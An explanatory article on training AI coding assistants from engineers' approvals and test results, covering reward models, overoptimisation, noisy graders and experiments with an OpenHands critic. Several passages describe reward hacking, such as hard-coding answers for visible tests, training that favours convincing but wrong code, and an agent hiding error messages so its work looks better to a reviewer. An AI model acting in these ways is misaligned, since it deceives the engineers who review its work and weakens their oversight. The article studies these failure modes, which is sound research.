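# Training AI coding assistants on software engineers' feedback, and how far that feedback can vouch for correct code

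## How engineers' judgements become a training signal

A coding assistant is software that uses a large language model to write or change code when a person asks for it. Early assistants mostly completed the line a programmer was typing, and later ones answered requests in a chat window. Current assistants are coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands over many steps to finish a programming task.

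Companies tune AI coding assistants partly on the judgements of software engineers. Some engineers are paid to compare and criticise code. Others supply judgements incidentally, by keeping or deleting code the assistant writes for them at work. Companies can turn either kind of judgement into a number and train the assistant to raise it. But engineers sometimes approve incorrect code, so it matters how reliably their approval indicates that code is correct.

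### Training a coding agent

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the research team at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gives a fairly typical description of how an agent works. The agent starts with a task and a codebase inside an isolated container. It picks an action, such as searching the code or running a command, receives the result, and picks the next action. Its answer is usually the state of the codebase when it stops. Its trajectory is the full record of its messages, commands, edits and results on one task.

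Training has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing and code. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce good examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes imitation of selected trajectories, followed by reinforcement learning from the results of running code, as the dominant way to build coding agents. Engineers' judgements can enter at either of the last two stages, as examples to copy or as part of the score.

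### One fix and the feedback it can get

Suppose a subscription service works out each customer's renewal date by adding 365 days to the start date. A customer who joined on 1 March 2023 gets a renewal date of 29 February 2024, a day early, and complains. An engineer asks a coding agent to make renewals fall on the same date a year later.

In version A, the agent replaces the addition with one line that keeps the day and month and raises the year by one. The visible tests, meaning the ones the agent can run, check three ordinary start dates, and all three pass. But for a customer who joined on 29 February 2024, the new line produces 29 February 2025, which doesn't exist, and the program crashes. Version B is a few lines longer and moves those customers to 28 February, as the company's billing rules require. Only version B is correct, meaning that it does what the task requires on all relevant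 inputs, regardless of who approves it.

An engineer could compare the two versions and pick one. Somebody in a hurry might well pick A, which is shorter and has a neat comment. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA with 8,857 comparisons of this sort on coding requests, made by people with work experience in software engineering. Three to five people judged each pair, rating one version from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other. They could search the web but not use a language model. On top of following the general guidelines, they were asked to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style.

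For each pair, Wang and colleagues then kept the three verdicts that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Agreement on the remaining coding pairs is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.897, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because of this filtering, as they acknowledge. Engineers can also agree perfectly and be wrong, for example if all three forget about leap days.

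A written critique can explain a judgement, as in "works for ordinary dates, crashes for anyone who joined on 29 February". *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset of critiques, each two to ten sentences long, on 18,404 coding responses. Each critique had to open with a grade, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". A rubric score splits such a grade into parts, so version A might get two out of five for correctness and five out of five for readability. If the developer adds these marks together, a high mark for readability can offset the marks lost for a missed case.

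Engineers can also repair the code themselves. For *HelpSteer3*, a separate group of annotators rewrote responses in line with the critiques, and a model can learn by imitating these corrected patches. The corrected coding responses were 782 characters longer on average, which Wang and colleagues attribute to extra comments and explanation, or to edge cases the original had missed. A correction leaves most of the original text unchanged, so a model that learns to reproduce corrections word by word can do fairly well by copying the original, and their trained model often did. The leap-day repair changes only a few lines in what may be a long file, so a model could copy almost all of the file correctly and still miss the fix.

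At work, engineers usually do none of this. They accept version A, delete it, or accept it and rewrite it an hour later, and the editor records what they did. The recorded event is an outcome proxy, meaning something observable that stands in for correctness. These events are easy to collect, and Cursor has used live feedback from its users in training. But the record doesn't show why an engineer accepted an edit, and the bug in version A can go unnoticed until someone signs up on a leap day.

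The last form is the merge decision. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before merging it into the main code. Maintainers have to live with what they merge, so one might expect them to apply a stricter standard. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, supports that. It covers agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. Maintainers would have refused roughly half of these solutions, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. The agents came from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after review, as a human contributor would. A refusal also need not mean that the code was wrong, since maintainers can turn down working code that is hard to read or does not fit the project.

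### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, and a training run can involve far too many attempts for engineers to score each one. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. The imitating model, called the reward model, is trained on human judgements to predict how people would score a new output. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard mathematics.

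The reward model reads a task and an output and returns a single number, r. Engineers supplied comparisons, not numbers, so something has to connect the two. That is the job of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A and B get equal scores, the predicted chance that an engineer prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1 higher, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. If A scores 2 higher, the chance is about 88%.

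Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices. For each pair it tries to make this loss small:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the engineer chose version A. If the reward model scores A higher by 1, it gives that choice a 73% chance, and the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If it scores B higher by 1, it gives the engineer's choice only a 27% chance, and the loss is about 1.31. Training also makes a larger correction when the reward model's scores contradict the engineer's choice. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used a variant of this loss that gives strong preferences more weight.

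The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so no value of r means "this code works". The loss also treats one program in every pair as the winner, even if both are broken. The NVIDIA annotators could answer that neither response was valid, but the dataset excludes every pair that got even one such answer. That is sensible cleaning for a dataset of preferences, but it means the reward model never learns what engineers do when both options are bad.

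With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the assistant itself to maximise, on average over its own outputs y to tasks x:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives output y, and π_start(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage began. The second term penalises drift from the starting model (averaged over outputs, it is the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence), and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an output that has become 20 times more likely since the start loses 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points of reward.

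The penalty on drift exists because the reward model learned from a limited range of outputs, and far outside that range its scores are closer to guesses. But the penalty doesn't fix wrong scores within that range. If the starting model already writes plenty of fixes like version A, and the reward model scores them highly, the assistant can write more of them with very little penalty.

### Reward from running tests

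A computer can run code, unlike an essay, so many developers skip the reward model for much of training and use an automated grader, a program that marks a solution right or wrong by running tests. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a code agent trained this way on about 90,000 tasks, drawn from problems that people had reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. Tests take little compute to run, and a good suite gives the same result every time. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls execution the most faithful reward available for code generation and recommends building on it wherever tests exist.

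A passing result is still only as informative as the tests behind it. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, point out that pass or fail is a coarse signal, which cannot rank two solutions that both pass, and that tests taken from real projects are sometimes too specific or have nothing to do with the problem at hand. (Some benchmark tests turn out to be flawed in just this way.)

A coarse reward can keep a model from learning, as the leap-day fix shows. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose five attempts are like version A and three are like version B. All eight pass the visible tests, so they get the same reward and zero credit, and the model learns nothing about 29 February from this task. If the reward also includes something for style, the credit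 depends only on differences in style. Cursor's team ran into a version of this problem with a common extra step that divides the credit by the spread of rewards in the group. They left the step out because it hugely magnified small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group was equally correct.

A better test is possible, but whoever writes it has to think of the leap day and know what the company wants to happen. The request was for "the same date a year later", which does not exist for 29 February. Real requests are often this incomplete. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares public benchmarks with tasks from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The typical description in the engineers' tasks was 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks, while the typical code change was far larger. Filling in what a short request leaves out requires judging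 what the requester intended, and so far that judgement comes mainly from people.

In the position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that tests, though precise and reproducible, cover only a narrow notion of whether code functions. They add that developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI tool for code. The tool then writes both the code and the tests, so the tests are no longer independent evidence. An agent that overlooked leap days when it wrote version A is unlikely to test for them.

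People also judge things no ordinary test measures, such as whether the next engineer can read the code and change it safely, so developers use both signals. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, to match human preferences in style and pull requests and to keep running tests until they pass. Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication to its reward for solving the task, and added further rewards when odd habits appeared, such as long stretches of reasoning left in code comments. The survey describes another design that counts a preference score only if the code has passed its tests. Under this design, an appealing explanation can't make up for failed tests, but version A would still get through.

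### Correctness, approval and imitated approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for three easily confused quantities. R* is correctness. R^human is a person's approval of the code, whether or not it is correct. R^train is the reward used in training, which usually imitates that approval. For version A, R* is 0. If the engineer skims it, R^human is 1. R^train is the reward model's prediction, and a model trained on the judgements of people who skim will probably predict approval.

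An experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how far human approval of code can be from correctness. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in for the judges. In a pilot study, the judges had checked each program with a couple of simple tests, so the stand-in approved any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two judges. Correctness, measured by the full set of tests, predicted the judges' verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49. The judges were ten college students with Python experience and a ten-minute limit, and working engineers may well do better.

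The NVIDIA data suggest the same thing. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on the coding comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, then tested it on the coding part of JudgeBench, a benchmark where only correctness decides which answer is better. It picked the better of two programs 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They hypothesise that the annotators were also weighing comments and style, as instructed. If so, the reward model learned the annotators' preferences reasonably well, but those preferences were based on more than the correctness that JudgeBench measures.

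Some reward models do not imitate people. The one in *SWE-RM* learned from trajectories that tests had marked as solved or unsolved, so it is closer to an automated grader that does not need to run the code. Shum and colleagues found that two such models could be about equally good at picking the best of several attempts and still differ sharply as training signals. The agent improved smoothly with one, but training collapsed with the other, which often gave high scores to bad attempts and low scores to good ones. A reward model used for training, whether it imitates tests or people, therefore has to score mediocre attempts accurately as well as pick out the best one.

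For a human judge, the corresponding error is approving incorrect code. In a position paper, Wang and colleagues measure how easy an agent's work is to verify by how often a person's verdict matches the truth. This measure is reasonable, but it combines two mistakes with very different consequences. Rejecting good code wastes time, while approving bad code puts a bug into the product and, if the verdict is used in training, rewards the model for the bug. The most important number is therefore the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that a judge approves.

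The chance that an approved program is correct also depends on how often the model writes correct programs. Suppose an engineer approves 90% of correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. If 40 programs in 100 are correct, the engineer approves 36 correct ones and 15 wrong ones, so an approved program has a 71% chance of being correct. If 80 in 100 are correct, the engineer approves 72 correct ones and 5 wrong ones, and the chance rises to 94%. An approval is therefore stronger evidence of correctness when the model is better, provided the false positive rate stays the same.

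Training can encourage reward hacking, which means raising the training score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Version A, as a one-off, is an ordinary mistake. An agent that stored the right answers for the three visible test dates and returned those would be hacking the automated grader, and anyone who read the code would notice. Hacking a reward that imitates approval can be harder to spot. If short fixes with confident comments win comparisons whether or not they handle leap days, training will favour them, and the engineer who reviews the result is the kind of person whose tastes the reward model learned.

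## What theory predicts when approval is the training target

How strongly an engineer's approval indicates correct code depends on both the engineer and the kind of code the model tends to write. Training on approvals changes what the model writes, so it can make approval a stronger or weaker sign of correctness even if the engineer reviews as carefully as before.

### What one approval is worth

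Let p be the share of all programs that are correct, t the share of correct programs the engineer approves, and f the false positive rate. Then a fraction pt of all programs is correct and approved, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong and approved. The share of approved programs that are correct is therefore:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

An approval multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f. For the engineer in the earlier example, who approves 90% of correct programs and 25% of wrong ones, t/f is 3.6, so even odds become 3.6 to 1, or a 78% chance that the program is correct.

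Even if this engineer never rejected a correct program, the odds that an approved program is correct would be only 4 to 1. To reach 19 to 1, or 95%, the engineer would have to approve fewer than 5% of the wrong programs.

But f depends on the model as well as the engineer, because it is an average over the wrong programs the model happens to write, and some bugs are much easier to catch than others. Almost anyone would reject a program that crashes on its first run, but it is easy to approve version A of the renewal fix, which crashes only for customers who joined on 29 February.

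### How feedback can help and then stop helping

Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, 5% are wrong but convincing, and 85% are visibly wrong. The engineer approves the correct and the convincing ones, so the approval rate is 15%.

If training removes only the visibly wrong programs, approval rises from 15% to 100% and correctness rises from 10% to 67%. The feedback has helped a lot, but correctness stops at 67% because the engineer approves every remaining program, so working and broken programs earn the same reward.

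The false positive rate has risen from 6% (5 of the 90 wrong programs) to 100%. Before training, an approval raised the chance that a program was correct from 10% to 67%. After training, the engineer approves every program, so an approval gives no information about whether a program is correct.

If convincing errors score even slightly higher than correct programs, perhaps because they are shorter, training can leave the model producing fewer correct programs than it did before. The best solution to the training objective with a drift penalty multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, a scoring advantage of 0.3 multiplies the ratio of convincing errors to correct programs by about 20. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an engineer comparing two programs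 with that difference in score would pick the convincing error only 57% of the time.

| | Before training | Equal scores | Convincing errors score 0.2 higher | Convincing errors score 0.3 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 67% | 21% | 9% |
| Wrong but convincing | 5% | 33% | 79% | 91% |
| Visibly wrong | 85% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Approved | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

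Even when convincing errors and correct solutions receive equal scores, training can favor the errors if they are easier to learn. Suppose training turns 17 of the 85 visibly wrong programs into correct ones and the other 68 into convincing errors. The share of programs that are correct rises from 10% to 27%, but the chance that an approved program is correct falls from 67% to 27%. This seems especially likely on hard tasks, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally. In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a correct solution that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

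### Random errors and shared errors

Adding more judges helps if they make their mistakes independently. If five such judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. But if all five forget about leap days, they all approve version A, and their vote is no better than one judge's.

Real panels fall somewhere in between. By a standard formula, n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.39, making them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independence would predict almost none. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten such judges are worth 3.51 independent ones and reports that shared errors persisted across different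 model families, prompt styles and training seeds. Engineers' errors may overlap less than language models' do, but engineers can share habits too, especially if they follow the same annotation guidelines.

Random and shared errors also affect training differently. Rad and colleagues analysed a grader that makes random mistakes at fixed rates. As long as t is larger than f, the share of wrong programs shrinks towards zero, and the mistakes only slow this down. If t equals f, the model stops improving, and if t is smaller, it gets worse. The three-group example starts with t far above f and ends with the two equal, which also explains why it gets stuck.

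In practice, random errors can still leave a model less accurate, because training has to stop at some point. Rad and colleagues also trained a model on Python tasks with artificial noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, reports that the model reached 20.8% accuracy with clean rewards. With t − f at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when the noise was mostly rejections of good code and 14.6% when it was mostly approvals of bad code.

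Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker to mark the answers. They compared random mistakes by the checker with mistakes the models could learn to trigger. Random mistakes delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. To create mistakes the models could trigger, they made the checker accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi put the final accuracy in the "python" run at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker.

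The outcome depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and whether answers with that habit tended to be better or worse than the rest. Common habits that went with bad answers caused collapse, while rare ones faded. The initial false positive rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range by keeping only one side of it, the initial false positive rate fell, but the result got worse.

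These errors were planted in arithmetic tasks, and the errors in real test suites may do less harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 Python tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with a different set of about 105 per task. The original, weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But the two trained models scored 0.20 points apart on new tasks, and Zhang's analysis ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. Nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, but such programs did not become more common over 400 training steps, and the model already made the same mistakes before training.

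This looks like the equal-scores case, where convincing errors persist but don't become dominant. One plausible reason is that each weak test let through a bug specific to its task, so the model had no general trick to learn. An engineer's preference for short code and tidy comments applies to every task, so it is more like the word "Certainly". Zhang's models were very small (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and the runs were short, so the result doesn't rule out convincing errors becoming more common in larger models.

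### Judging from part of the record

The cases so far assume that the engineer can see the whole program. With an agent, a reviewer may see the final code and a summary but not the commands that produced them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards in that situation. In its model, the judge sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the attempt by its expected value under that belief. Training then maximises how good the work looks to the judge, which can differ from how good it is.

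In one example, an agent's task is to install graphics-card software, and it can suppress error messages. The log shows a successful installation whether or not the agent suppresses errors. If the log shows neither a success nor an error, the agent may have hidden a failed installation or never attempted one.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −8 and not trying 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Trying and reporting errors is then worth 1 point on average, while trying and hiding them is worth −1. But if the judge thinks only 10% of silent logs conceal a failure and the rest mean the assistant didn't try, the judge values a silent log at −0.8. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 2.6 points, more than honest reporting. Honest reporting would score higher only if the judge thought more than half of silent logs concealed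 a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the judge overestimates the agent's work by more and the work's apparent value goes up. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent puts effort into looking good that would be better used elsewhere. In their example, a successful installation prints nothing. If the judge distrusts silence, the agent learns to print a long log that the judge would rather not read. A coding agent might similarly pad its answer with test output and explanations that nobody needs.

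Their main theorem compares the best behaviour according to the judge's view with the truly best behaviour. If neither is also optimal by the other standard, then the behaviour that looks best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- What happened fully determines what the judge sees.
- The developer has unlimited comparisons, and training finds the best solution.
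- The judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the expected value of each attempt.
- The learning method treats the judge as someone who saw everything.
- The judge's beliefs do not adjust to the agent's actual behaviour.

The last assumption matters a lot, because a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would give accurate feedback on average even without seeing anything. An engineer who has learned an agent's bad habits should therefore be harder to mislead, though no real engineer comes close to that ideal. The theorem also doesn't quantify the harm. Strictly, it applies to an engineer who never sees the log, not to one who reads version A in full and forgets about leap days, although the effect on training could be similar.

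Lang and colleagues suggest building the judge's beliefs into the learning method. In small simulations, this method found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had not, although they attribute one of the three to luck. The method requires knowing what the judge believes, and even then the judge's choices sometimes fit several different goals.

### Over-optimising a reward model

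Training usually relies on a reward model that imitates human approval, and the imitation adds errors of its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimising too hard against such a model. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human labellers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, first rose and then fell, even though the small model's score was higher than before.

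They measured drift as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted two curves to the gold score R. The first is for best-of-n, which means sampling n outputs and keeping the one the reward model likes most:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 outputs, and falls back to zero at d = 4. Larger reward models had smaller b, so the decline was milder.

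Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation moves the outputs away from the ones the small reward model learned from. For example, the model might have learned to reward length from data in which longer answers were better, and keep rewarding it after it stops helping. Simple random noise doesn't explain the decline. If the model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise had bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, half of every gain in the model's score would be real and the gold score would keep rising.

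Those experiments used GPT-3-era models and general written instructions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in methods that train the assistant directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to their results.

Gao and colleagues also had no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. The achievable gain grows roughly as:

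√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift, measured as KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the best achievable gain by only about 41%. The safe amount of drift also grows with log M, and drifting further risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model. The prediction fitted well, though in some of the tests linear growth in log M fitted about equally well. Randomly altering about a third of the labels left the pattern intact, which is more evidence that random errors are the less harmful kind.

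These curves all describe the gap between a reward model and whoever supplied its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not capture a second gap, between the labels and what people really want. For code, this is the gap between approval and correctness. With enough comparisons, a reward model could imitate an engineer perfectly, including the engineer's leap-day approvals.

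### Fresh labels, drift penalties and mixed rewards

Developers don't have to optimise one frozen reward model indefinitely. They can collect fresh labels on the coding assistant's latest outputs, penalise drift, and combine approval with other rewards.

Fresh labels help. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement learning curve that splitting a drift of d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, should add b·d·log k to the gold score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with small models and simulated labels. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, and the gains faded after the third round. Keeping all the earlier labels and restarting from the original model each round worked most reliably, since models that had already over-optimised were hard to correct.

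In those simulations, the labeller was right by definition, but an engineer who overlooks leap days will overlook them in every round. Fresh labels alone therefore leave the three-group example at 67%.

Drift penalties give only limited protection. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the drift but did not give a better gold score for the same amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A limit on drift is also hard to set. In the three-group example, reaching 67% correct takes a KL divergence of about 1.9, and the bad outcome with 9% correct takes about 2.6, so a limit loose enough to allow the improvement is close to one that allows the bad outcome.

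Mixed rewards look more promising, because tests and engineers can miss different bugs. If tests catch four out of five convincing errors, the share of convincing errors in the example drops from 5% to 1%, and the ceiling rises from 67% to 91%. If the tests miss the same bugs as the engineer, as the three visible tests for version A do, the ceiling stays at 67%.

Egashira and colleagues tested an idealised mixture by switching between their faulty checker and a perfect one. Using the perfect checker at one step in ten was mostly enough to fix the runs that had stalled, but the runs that had collapsed needed it at every second step. In most cases the models still kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

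Developers have no perfect checker for code, so very careful review would have to take its place. The evidence for other defences is limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried defences against learnable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no training studies on graders for multi-step agents.

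## Training experiments: what engineers' feedback adds

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent that developers use on their own projects, and its logs help to show what became of the code it wrote. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used those logs to train a critic, a model that evaluates a coding agent's work. They compared it with critics trained only on a benchmark's test results, so their experiments give some idea of what developers' decisions add.

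### Turning conversations into labels

A developer may ask for a feature, complain about the result and then ask for something else, so one conversation can contain both good and bad work. Wang and colleagues therefore split each conversation into segments, each starting with a message from the user and ending when the agent reports that it has finished. They got 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations.

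They then traced what happened to each segment's code. When an agent makes a commit (a saved set of changes), the commit's identifier appears in the output of the agent's commands. Wang and colleagues searched for these identifiers and matched them to the commits in pull requests, each of which can contain several. If the evidence was ambiguous, they left the segment unlabelled.

For a segment s, code survival is the fraction of the agent's lines that remain in the final merged change:

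survival(s) = (lines from s's commits that remain in the merged change) / (all lines that s's commits added or modified)

Suppose the agent commits version A of the renewal fix, which is one line, and nine lines of tests. If an engineer spots the leap-day bug and rewrites the renewal line before merging, nine of the ten lines remain and survival is 0.9. Survival is 1 if nobody spots the bug, so the agent scores higher when engineers miss it.

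The other label is whether the pull request was merged. Every segment linked to a pull request gets the same merge label, even if a later segment replaced all of its code.

Only 5,349 segments (4%) have a survival label, and only 9,750 (6%) have a merge label. To use the unlabeled segments as well, Wang and colleagues defined 24 rubrics, mostly yes-or-no questions about a segment. Thirteen are about the agent, such as whether it misunderstood the request or skipped reasonable tests. Nine are about the user's reply, such as whether the user asked to undo the work, and two are about technical failures like a network outage.

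OpenAI's o3 model, not an engineer, answered these questions for the 151,837 segments, after reading each segment and the user's next message, if there was one. Its input didn't include whether the code survived. Language models also proposed the behaviours to look for, and human experts then refined the list. Developers' opinions enter the rubrics only through o3's interpretation of their follow-up messages.

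The rubrics predict whether code passes tests much better than whether developers keep it, and the two measures are quite different. On SWE-bench Verified, attempts that o3 marked as incomplete were 21 percentage points less likely to pass. In real use, where success means that developers kept the code, incomplete work did about 1 point better than other work, well within the noise. Attempts that went round in circles had a 20-point lower success rate on the benchmark but a 6-point higher one in real use. A request to remove or undo code did predict failure in real use, by 13 points. The mismatch may arise because developers finish incomplete work in a later segment, so the earlier lines survive, or because o3 misjudges long conversations.

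### Predicting what developers keep

The critic is a small language model (4 billion parameters) that reads a segment and predicts both the rubric answers and the chance of success. Wang and colleagues tested it on segments it had not been trained on and measured its AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful segment higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

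Critics trained only on benchmark data scored 0.48 at predicting merges and 0.45 at predicting survival, no better than guessing. With real data, the best critic scored 0.69 on survival. That version counted a segment as a success only if all of its code survived. A version that counted half or more as a success scored 0.54, and one that estimated the fraction of code that survived scored 0.51.

Real data clearly helped, but the reasons for the best result are less clear. Critics trained on survival scored 0.69 with the rubrics and 0.65 without them. With 1,083 test segments, the sampling error on each score is roughly 0.03 either way, so the rubrics may have added little here. Wang and colleagues also conclude that survival is a better label than merging, since the critic trained on merging with rubrics scored only 0.58. But they tested each critic against its own label, and without rubrics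 the scores were almost equal, at 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merging.

We can also use their figures to roughly estimate the critic's false positive rate, if we treat full survival as correctness. About 54% of the test segments were successes. The best critic approved 87% of these, and 60% of its approvals were right, so it also approved about 68% of the failures. Its approval therefore multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.3, compared with 3.6 for the engineer's approval in the earlier example. Some of this weakness is probably unavoidable, because developers also delete good code when their plans change.

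### Picking the best of several attempts

A critic can still be useful if an agent tries the same problem several times and submits the attempt the critic scores highest. Wang and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified, judging success by tests, some of which were flawed. Each problem had eight attempts, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On 148 of the 500 problems, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so the choice of attempt mattered.

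Random picks solved 57.9% of those 148 problems, and the best critic's picks solved 73.8%. This gain of about 16 points is very unlikely to be luck, since the sampling error is about 7 points. It amounts to about 24 more problems solved, or just under 5 points on the full benchmark.

The critic trained only on benchmark data solved 45.6%, worse than picking at random. It is odd that a critic trained on test results was bad at predicting them, and the small training set (4,238 trajectories) may explain this.

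It's also hard to say how much of the gain comes from developers. The critic trained on survival without rubrics solved 63.6%, so o3's labels seem to account for much of the improvement. A critic that learned the rubrics from real conversations but took its success labels only from tests would help separate the two contributions.

The gains were much smaller, 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus, when the critic chose among four attempts by the same model. The combined set offers more choice, with eight attempts, but a critic can also do well on it by recognising which attempts came from the stronger model.

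### Choosing what an agent learns from

Wang and colleagues also used the data to train an agent, which tests more directly whether developers' decisions can improve the code an agent writes. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, to imitate three equally large sets of segments. One set contained the 3,673 segments whose code had survived in full, another contained the segments the critic scored highest, and the last was a random sample. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, with a 95% range for the sampling error.

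| Training data | Solved, out of 500 | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 233 | 46.6% | 42.2–51.0% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% | 41.8–50.6% |
| Chosen by the critic | 239 | 47.8% | 43.4–52.2% |
| Code that survived in full | 252 | 50.4% | 46.0–54.8% |

If each of these four results came from a separate set of problems, two of them would have to differ by about 6.2 points for sampling error to be an unlikely explanation. The largest gap is 4.2 points, so none of the differences would be large enough.

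But all four models attempted the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise. Only problems that one model solved and the other failed help show which is better. The model trained on surviving code solved 19 more problems than the base model. By the usual test for paired results, that difference is significant if there were no more than about 90 such problems (say, 55 that only the trained model solved and 36 that only the base model solved). The totals don't show how many there were. The critic-selected model solved only six more than the base model, which would be significant only if there were fewer than ten such problems between those two, and that is implausible for models with different training.

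Training on surviving code is therefore plausibly better than using the base model or training on the random sample, but this is unproven. There is no good evidence that the critic's selection helped, or that surviving code is better training data than critic-selected code. The calculation also doesn't account for random variation between training runs of the same model.

Even if the advantage is real, it may come from training on finished work and have little to do with developers' judgement. A segment has a survival label only if it led to a commit in a pull request, while a random segment might contain a question or an abandoned idea. A fairer comparison would use code that the agent committed and developers later removed.

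### A reward model trained on test results

The reward model in *SWE-RM* learned from test results instead of developers' decisions, which gave Shum and colleagues far more labels. They tried training sets of up to 100,000 trajectories and found that reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes did worse when they had more attempts to choose from. Each extra attempt is another chance for the model to mistakenly give a bad one the highest score. The OpenHands critic had 4,266 survival labels, so it may also have had too little data.

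The approach works well with plenty of data. Using the final reward model to pick the best of 32 attempts raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Max, a larger model, from 67.0% to 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

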